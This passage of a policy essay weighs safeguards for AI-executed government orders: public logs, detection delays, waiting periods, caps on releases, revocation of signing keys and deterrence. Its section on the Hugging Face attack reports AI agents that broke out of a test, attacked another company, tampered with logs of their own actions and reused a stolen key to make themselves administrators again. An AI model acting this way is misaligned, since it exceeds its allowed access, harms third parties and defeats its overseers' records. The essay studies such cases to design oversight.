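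The proof shows only that the service followed the rule, and the rule may be bad. If the court had approved a program that always outputs "yes", every search would come with a valid proof, including a search for the journalist's sources. Someone outside the service and the court, such as a parliamentary committee, would still have to read L. Many legal tests are also hard to write as a program. The FBI's "reasonably likely" test for searching Section 702 data, for example, requires judgement.

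The service also writes x itself, so the proof succeeds even if an analyst enters a false location for the caller. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't force log entries to match real events. Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues add in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* that earlier ledger schemes don't force agencies to log a request before they get the data. Their design resembles transparent decryption, except that the trustees are a changing committee, which checks a proof that a signed warrant exists. The target doesn't find out, but the public gets statistics and an auditor can examine each decision later. Fetzer and colleagues say the system's encrypted messages are still too large for practical use.

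A state could avoid most of these problems by having no secret rules. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) defends an "openness principle", under which any process that handles the private data of people not under suspicion must follow public, unclassified rules. The details of a particular investigation can stay secret.

Their work also shows that public rules need not ruin an investigation. To catch a group of bank robbers, the FBI had collected records of about 150,000 phones near three banks and looked for the one present at every robbery. Segal and colleagues describe a public procedure in which several agencies process encrypted records together and decrypt only the records of phones that appear in every set. Any agency can stop the decryption by deleting its key, for example if the search finds far more people than expected.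 The procedure took 10.5 minutes on 150,000 records.

Under the openness principle, the satellite rule could remain secret only if the service already had a warrant for each caller. If the AI system searched everyone's calls for suspicious phrases, the service would have to publish the rule, and some targets would move to another network. That would be a real loss to intelligence, but publishing a general description such as "calls that pass through foreign satellites" would reduce it.

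### Public counts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has published yearly figures on surveillance since 2014, the year after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked details of secret programmes. Congress has since required it to publish many of these figures. According to the latest edition of ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the number of foreign targets under Section 702 rose about 20%, from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025. The number of search terms the FBI used for Americans rose from 5,518 to 7,413.

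Members of Congress can use these figures to decide what to ask about, but they can rarely find the answers in them. ODNI lists possible reasons the figures change, such as world events, new technology and shifts in targets' behaviour, but says it often can't disclose the real ones without revealing sensitive information. A reader therefore can't tell whether the extra 57,999 targets reflect a new threat or a lower standard for choosing targets.

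ODNI did explain one large change. The number of Americans whose names the National Security Agency (NSA) revealed to other agencies on request almost doubled, from 12,873 to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, a citizen might have suspected widespread spying on Americans.

What a log counts matters as much as the total. The surveillance court approves categories of intelligence under Section 702, including one for drug trafficking that it added in April 2025, and the agencies then choose the targets. A log with one entry for each court approval would hide the growth in targets. The number of targets can also understate how many people a search covers. Segal and colleagues calculate that if each person phones 30 others, a search for everyone within three calls of one suspect covers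 about 27,000 people.

Counts also miss whatever an agency doesn't define as a search, such as the FBI's earlier use of a filter to pick out Americans' messages. Homeland Security News Wire's critical commentary *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the CIA and the NSA did the same. The Volokh Conspiracy's more reassuring account of the oversight board's report says that the FBI now records each use of such a filter as several searches. The two accounts may describe different tools or different periods. A recent court opinion that might settle the question is still secret.

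Counts of military strikes have a shorter history. In July 2016, President Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish a yearly total of strikes against terrorists outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of the dead. The first release covered 2009 to 2015 and reported 473 strikes that killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The government acknowledged that outside groups' estimates of civilian deaths ranged from about 200 to 900. Because it published no list of individual strikes, outsiders couldn't tell which deaths the government and these groups disagreed about.

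The Trump administration published no figures for 2017. In March 2019, President Trump revoked the reporting requirement, which the White House called superfluous because Congress had separately told the Defense Department to report civilian casualties. That law didn't cover strikes by the CIA. One president had created the requirement by executive order, so another could revoke it without Congress. A requirement to publish counts of AI orders should therefore be in a statute.

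### Publication after a delay

Delay can reduce the harm of publishing a full order. A raid is no longer a surprise the day after it happens, though the order may still reveal tactics the army wants to reuse. An informant's family may be at risk for 50 years. The law should therefore set different delays for different parts of an order. For a strike, the ministry might publish the date and legal basis after three months and the text after ten years, and keep an informant's identity secret for life. This works only if each part has its own commitment.

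A legal deadline may not be enough to ensure publication. US law requires the director of national intelligence and the attorney general to review significant opinions of the surveillance court and publish as much as possible, or at least an unclassified summary. The court signed an opinion on Section 702 on 17 March 2026, so the government had 180 days, until 13 September, to release it. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in July that he expected to publish it in time, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that the opinion was still secret on 16 November, 64 days after the deadline.

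The delay is politically useful to the government. Congress is debating whether to renew Section 702, which lapsed in June, although the March ruling lets collection continue until March 2027. According to press reports cited by IBTimes UK, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires. Two senators accuse the administration of hiding the opinion to secure renewal. Eight days after the ruling, the government issued a fact sheet that gave the FBI's compliance rate for searches of Americans as 98.9%. According to IBTimes UK, none of the seven fact sheets from that month mentioned the court's findings.

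People outside the government know about this opinion only because senators and journalists drew attention to it. A public commitment with a release date would have let everyone see that the deadline had been missed, but it wouldn't have forced anyone to publish. Forcing publication requires someone outside the executive to hold the text or a key to it, as the trustees do for sealed police orders. A judge could extend the delay, as with those orders, for example if a source were still at risk. In the United States, the executive would probably also argue that only the president may decide to release classified information, and the courts might have to settle that first.

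### Congress and military AI

Armies already use general-purpose AI systems. Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the American raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and for targeting during fighting with Iran. Anthropic has since sued the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk. On 26 March 2026, a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction. O'Keefe writes that the dispute has intensified a debate about autonomous weapons, AI analysis of intelligence, and who decides what a contract for "any lawful use" allows.

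His answer is to make the president ask Congress first. The default ban on AI in dangerous government functions would work roughly as follows.

1. Agencies develop and test a system with a generous budget, which needs no special approval.
2. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal, with the test results, the safeguards, the permitted users and purposes, and the changes that agencies may later make.
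3. The two sides negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill that allows this particular system.
4. If the agency breaks the conditions, the approval can lapse. Officials and suppliers who wilfully ignore the ban face civil and criminal penalties.

Narrow AI systems that could not replace many officials would be exempt. O'Keefe compares the procedure to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. He argues that if one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as who is in charge.

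He thinks the strongest objection is that Congress is too divided and inexpert for the task, and that gridlock could leave the government without useful technology. He replies that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses decided even the number of troops and their daily rations. He also proposes a new congressional office with technical experts, separate staffs for the majority and the minority, and cleared employees who could examine classified systems, which is the kind of help Senator Rockefeller lacked in 2003.

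The president would have to sign the default ban, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto. O'Keefe's examples of functions to restrict are mostly domestic, so a system that selects targets abroad might need no approval. Bills are normally public, but Congress could put sensitive details in a classified annex, as it does with intelligence budgets.

Forethought puts more weight on watching systems after deployment. For example, it proposes software that would flag suspicious AI behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. It also wants Congress' audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to have more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI, and it wants legal protection for national security staff who take concerns to Congress. It points out that AI systems should be easier to audit than people in some ways, because they often write out their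 reasoning and create records automatically.

For weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorize an action, limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and restricting where a weapon can operate. It notes that the only specific control on autonomous weapons is currently a Defense Department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time. Forethought accepts that some safeguards would slow the adoption of AI and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition, so it prefers measures that reduce military capability only slightly.

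Automatic flagging could catch improper orders that prior approval misses. But the software would raise false alarms, and it would run on the executive's machines, where an administrator could switch it off. A judge who received a warning could order the agency to stop but might be unable to tell the public. A committee could hold hearings and threaten the agency's budget, but its majority might belong to the president's party and ignore the warning.

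To make warnings harder to ignore, the software could send each one to both bodies and to the minority's staff, and record a cryptographic commitment to it in the padded public log. A later inquiry could then establish what the software had reported and when.

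## The time between an order and its discovery

An inspector who reads every mandate may well notice the journalist order of 17 March, but by then the AI system will already have acted on it. The detection delay is the time between an improper order and the moment when someone with the power to stop it knows enough to do so. This delay determines how much of the harm a log can still prevent.

### Seven days and seven hours

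Suppose the inspector recognises the order at the first reading, and the steps take these times:

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The entry reaches the copies of the log that outsiders read | 1 hour |
| Reading | Someone opens the entry and marks it as odd | 6 hours |
| Review | The inspector finds out whose car it is and compares the order with the case file | 2 days |
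| Decision | A judge hears the ministry and revokes the order | 5 days |

The total delay, D, is 175 hours, or about 7.3 days. If an order lasts for a time T and its harm builds up evenly, stopping it after this delay prevents a share 1 − D/T of the harm, or none if D is longer than T. The share is 76% for a 30-day surveillance order. It is zero for a ten-minute search, because the search ends before any outsider has a copy of the entry.

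The journalist order is a mixture of the two. It covers 137 days of records, from 1 December to 16 April. The database already held 107 of those days when the official signed the order, and the AI system can search them in minutes. Revoking the order after 7.3 days protects only the last 23 days of records, about a sixth of the total. An official looking for the journalist's sources probably cares most about the months when she met them.

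Faster software would hardly shorten the delay, because publication and reading take only seven of the 175 hours. Even the 24 hours that certificate logs usually allow for adding an entry would lengthen the total by only 13%. The judge's decision takes more than two thirds of the time. If the law let the inspector suspend an order for a week while the judge considers it, the delay would fall to 55 hours, and the inspector could prevent 92% of the harm from a 30-day order. She would sometimes suspend a proper order by mistake. For the burglary order, this would delay the search by a few days, since the cameras keep recording and the police can search the records later. A kidnapping is more urgent, so the judge should be able to lift a suspension within hours.

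These figures also hold only if she catches every improper order. If she catches 70% of them, stopping 30-day orders after 7.3 days prevents only about 53% of the harm on average. If an order is sealed or secret, nobody outside can catch what she misses until the contents become public.

### The stolen Microsoft key

Real delays have often been longer. Fina's false certificates were in public logs for 561 days before anyone publicly pointed them out, and Symantec's improper test certificates dated back more than six years.

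In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading other people's email using a stolen Microsoft signing key. The key let them forge tokens, the signed statements that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The servers accepted the forgeries because the signatures were valid. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and security experts, counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

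The State Department was the first victim to notice. On 15 June, its security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail, and on 16 June an alert rule they had written went off several times. The rule used a log of which mailbox items someone had opened. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the staff investigated and told Microsoft the same day. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June.

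The earliest known access was on 15 May, 31 days before anyone noticed. The victim told Microsoft a day later, and Microsoft took another eight days to shut the hackers out. Between 21 and 24 June, they got into six more State Department accounts. Microsoft had first assumed that they were using stolen passwords or compromised devices, which are much more common than a stolen signing key. The Board criticises the company for relying on a customer to detect the theft. If Microsoft had compared the tokens in use with a record of the tokens it had issued, it would have seen which ones were forged.

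The true delay may have been longer, because the start date of 15 May comes from logs that Microsoft normally kept for only 30 days. The Board recommends that cloud companies give customers such logs without extra charge and keep them for at least six months. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft could not say how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. The agents were supposed to be solving security exercises in an isolated environment. A log of orders would have shown only a routine test, so the case offers little evidence about recognising improper orders. But its dates show how long people took to notice AI agents doing harm, trace them to their owner and stop them.

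| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
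| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |

OpenAI therefore connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after it began. For most of that time, the company did not know there was anything to look for. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had by then reported the attack to law enforcement.

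Hugging Face, the victim, was quicker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

AI can shorten the reading in this way, but people still have to decide what to do. OpenAI's August technical report describes the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff investigated, traced the activity to the security test, and saw that the agents were using an internal file service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Publication and reading had worked, but the decision was wrong. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier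 response.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Staff still have to make that decision, according to OpenAI's report, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic. The company is only now building a mechanism that ends a test when nobody responds. An automatic stop would matter more than a faster alert, because on 27 June people saw the alert and let the test go on. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

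Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents also put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. This is another reason to keep a second record outside the AI system's control.

### Matching the safeguard to the harm

No realistic improvement would make the ministry's delay shorter than the few minutes a database search takes. Some orders therefore need, in addition to the log, a safeguard that works before the harm is done. The choice of safeguard depends on how fast the order does harm, whether anyone can undo that harm, and whether the order could still serve its proper purpose if it had to wait.

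| Kind of order | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A court can undo the harm | Suspending a taxi licence | Publication alone |
| The harm is permanent, but the order can wait | Deleting an archive, or changing the AI system's standing instructions | A public waiting period |
| The harm is fast and permanent, and the order can't wait | Firing at a vehicle | Several approvers |
| The harm is fast and grows with the amount released | Searching stored records, or paying out money | A cap on what one order can release |

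Reversible harm can become permanent if it is discovered too late. A court can unfreeze a company's bank account after a week, but if wages were due on the third day, the company may no longer exist. The ministry should sort orders by how long their effects stay reversible and compare those times with how long orders actually take to be discovered.

A waiting period prevents all the harm only if it is longer than the detection delay. That delay is 7.3 days, and few police forces would accept so long a wait. If the inspector can suspend orders herself, three days would be enough. Changes to standing instructions and to the list of signing keys are rarely urgent, so the log can publish them in full and the gate can hold them for three days. This gives anyone who objects time to go to court.

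Publishing the burglar's order before it takes effect would warn him, but the order could wait out of public view, with only the inspector reading it in full. The ministry could also split a camera order in two, so that the live search begins at once and the search of stored records waits three days. Those records won't disappear if the roads agency has to preserve them. This would have protected the journalist's 107 days of past movements, which revoking the order can't do once the records have been searched. The burglary investigation would lose some time, and a kidnapping would go through the emergency path.

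Having several approvers allows orders that can't wait to be checked before they are signed. This safeguard easily fails, as it did with the journalist order, whose second approver was the deputy of the man who signed it. If two approvers each independently stopped 60% of improper orders, together they would stop 84%, but if the second followed the first, they would still stop only 60%. At least one approver should therefore come from an institution whose staff the issuer can't promote, dismiss or pay. Approvers who see dozens of orders a day will also start to sign without reading, so it makes sense to reserve this safeguard for the few orders that can kill or imprison someone.

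If the gate caps releases at c records a day and abuse takes D days to detect, an abuser gets at most cD records before somebody stops him. If a record is one camera's recordings for one day, the burglary order requires 2,440 records and the journalist order 356,200. A cap of 10,000 records a day would not affect the burglary search, but the journalist search would have obtained only about 73,000 records, a fifth of the total, when the judge revoked the order after 7.3 days.

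The cap has to apply to the whole office, or the official could sign 36 smaller orders on the same day. It protects a population better than it protects one person, because an official who already knows where the journalist works could ask for just the two cameras outside her office, which comes to only 214 units for the 107 past days. The waiting period is a better safeguard against a search like that.

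### South Korea, December 2024

On 3 December 2024, at 10:27 p.m., President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He also ordered military commanders to seize the National Assembly to stop its members from voting the declaration down. Crowds gathered outside the building, and 190 of the 300 members got in, some by climbing over the fence. At about 1 a.m., all 190 voted to lift martial law. Yoon agreed to do so at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after his announcement.

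All four parts of the delay were unusually short. The president published the declaration himself, and the whole country heard it at once. Nobody needed a case file to understand it. The constitution let one body end martial law by a simple majority, so its members knew what to do and how many votes they needed. The journalist order has none of these advantages. To act on it as quickly, an inspector would need a clear rule that such an order breaks and the power to suspend the order without anyone else's approval.

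Martial law has to be public to have its effect, so the case doesn't show that a log would have revealed the plan. The orders to the commanders were private, and the details came out over the following days, largely because commanders talked. If Yoon had given those orders to AI systems, a log that the systems had to check before acting could have replaced the commanders' testimony, but not their refusals to obey. Assembly members would also have had to see the log within minutes, because AI-controlled forces might have closed the building well before one o'clock.

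The sanctions took much longer. The first impeachment vote against Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away, and a second succeeded a week later. On 3 January his security service blocked the first attempt to arrest him, and police and investigators detained him on 15 January. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, four months after the declaration, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison.

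### Revoking keys and repairing the damage

Once somebody has established that an order is improper, the first task is to stop the key that signed it from signing more. A judge orders key 31 revoked, the log records the revocation, and the gate rejects the key from its next checkpoint onwards. Its holder, the head of investigations, should get a new key if a thief took the old one, but must not get one if he abused it himself, so neither he nor his staff can have the power to issue keys.

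After the key is revoked, someone must still decide what to do with the orders already signed with it. If nobody knows when the thief got the key, every order signed since it was last known to be safe is in doubt. The log lists all these orders, and the links to parent orders let the inspector trace any powers that the AI system has passed on to other agents. Microsoft faced the same problem. Besides invalidating the stolen key, it had to clear stored data in several of its systems so that credentials derived from the key would stop working. The hackers switched almost immediately to phishing, tricking people into giving up their passwords.

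A clean-up may achieve nothing if it misses one copy of a key. According to OpenAI's report, agents in a separate test on 19 July found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a shared store. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, but this doesn't help for long if someone can still sign new credentials. OpenAI also rebuilt the affected systems and shut down the research model that had led the attack.

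Undoing the effects of an order is harder. A court can unfreeze an account, release a prisoner or bar prosecutors from using the camera records, but the head of investigations will still know whom the journalist met. The best remaining remedy is to tell the journalist quickly, so that she can warn her sources. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that some victims of the Microsoft theft overlooked their warnings or took them for spam. If the inspector includes the random string for the plate number, as with the florist's van, the journalist can check that the warning is real.

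Prosecutors would have a good starting point, because the log records the text of the order, the key used and the time. They would still have to prove who used the key and why. The Hugging Face case did not even have a suspect in the usual sense, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. CyberScoop reports that the disclosure led 15 state attorneys general to write to OpenAI demanding more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

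### A sanction the offender does not control

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority without any prosecution by no longer accepting its certificates, which can put it out of business, as happened to DigiNotar. The authority can't stop them because it doesn't control the browsers.

The sanction is harder to use against a large offender. After further faults were discovered in 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out their trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold that business to a competitor. Chrome didn't finish removing trust until October 2018, because doing so immediately would have broken many websites.

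A police ministry has a similar hold over the institutions that deal with it. If the roads agency rejected all of the ministry's orders, it would also block useful ones, such as the search for the burglars' van. Citizens can't switch police forces the way website owners could switch from Symantec to another authority. A narrower sanction is more credible. The roads agency could reject orders from one office, or require a judge's signature on that office's orders for the next six months. Banks, courts and foreign police forces that receive the ministry's requests could do the same. The law should set out these steps in advance. Otherwise, the agency will have to choose between breaking its duty to cooperate and helping an abuser.

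### Whether a log deters

The argument for deterrence is simple. Let p be the chance that somebody detects an improper order, s the chance that a penalty follows detection, L the offender's loss from the penalty, and G the gain from the abuse. A calculating official holds back if

p × s × L > G.

Suppose an official would lose ten times as much from the penalty as they would gain from the abuse, and half of detected offenders are punished. If 5% of improper orders are detected, the expected penalty is 0.25 times the gain, and the official goes ahead. If a log raises the detection rate to 70%, the expected penalty is 3.5 times the gain, and the official holds back.

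Nobody appears to have measured this effect for a log of orders. In the American number-plate searches, officers looked up their former partners hundreds of times, even though they could have known that the system was recording them. They probably assumed, often correctly, that nobody read the records, and a log that nobody reads leaves p almost unchanged.

The calculation also fails for someone who expects to control the courts and the police afterwards. If he puts s at 2%, the left side is only 0.2 times his gain even when detection is certain, so a better log would make no difference. A president planning to seize power is in this position. He may think that success will bring him immunity and that, once he has begun, stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

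The best reply is that publicity can make his plan fail, whether or not anyone punishes him. Forethought argues that takeovers typically need secrecy because too many people would oppose them if they knew. Yoon's declaration shows how much opponents can do within hours. A log that everyone reads also helps them act together. An officer who is alone in refusing an illegal order risks a court martial. If he knows that his colleagues have read the same entry, and that they know he has read it, he has much more reason to expect others to refuse too than a private rumour would give him.

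This effect may begin before any order exists. In its report on coups, Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards that remove the opportunity could prevent the attempt. It concedes that a powerful leader could dismantle many safeguards on the way to power, but notes that one side alone can't remove others, such as technically enforced terms of service. A log with outside witnesses and a gate run by another institution would have a similar advantage, because switching either off would require other people's cooperation or be visible to them.

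The reply has two serious difficulties. First, some leaders want publicity, because announcing an order openly can persuade undecided people that resistance is hopeless. Second, publicity helps only while the plan still depends on people who can refuse. AI systems could replace those people, so Forethought recommends that armies buy their systems from several suppliers, in addition to limiting how much autonomous force one person can command. The same applies to the police ministry. If its AI system could find, arrest and detain people without help from a roads agency, a court or any officer, citizens could read every order in the log but would have nobody to ask to disobey it.
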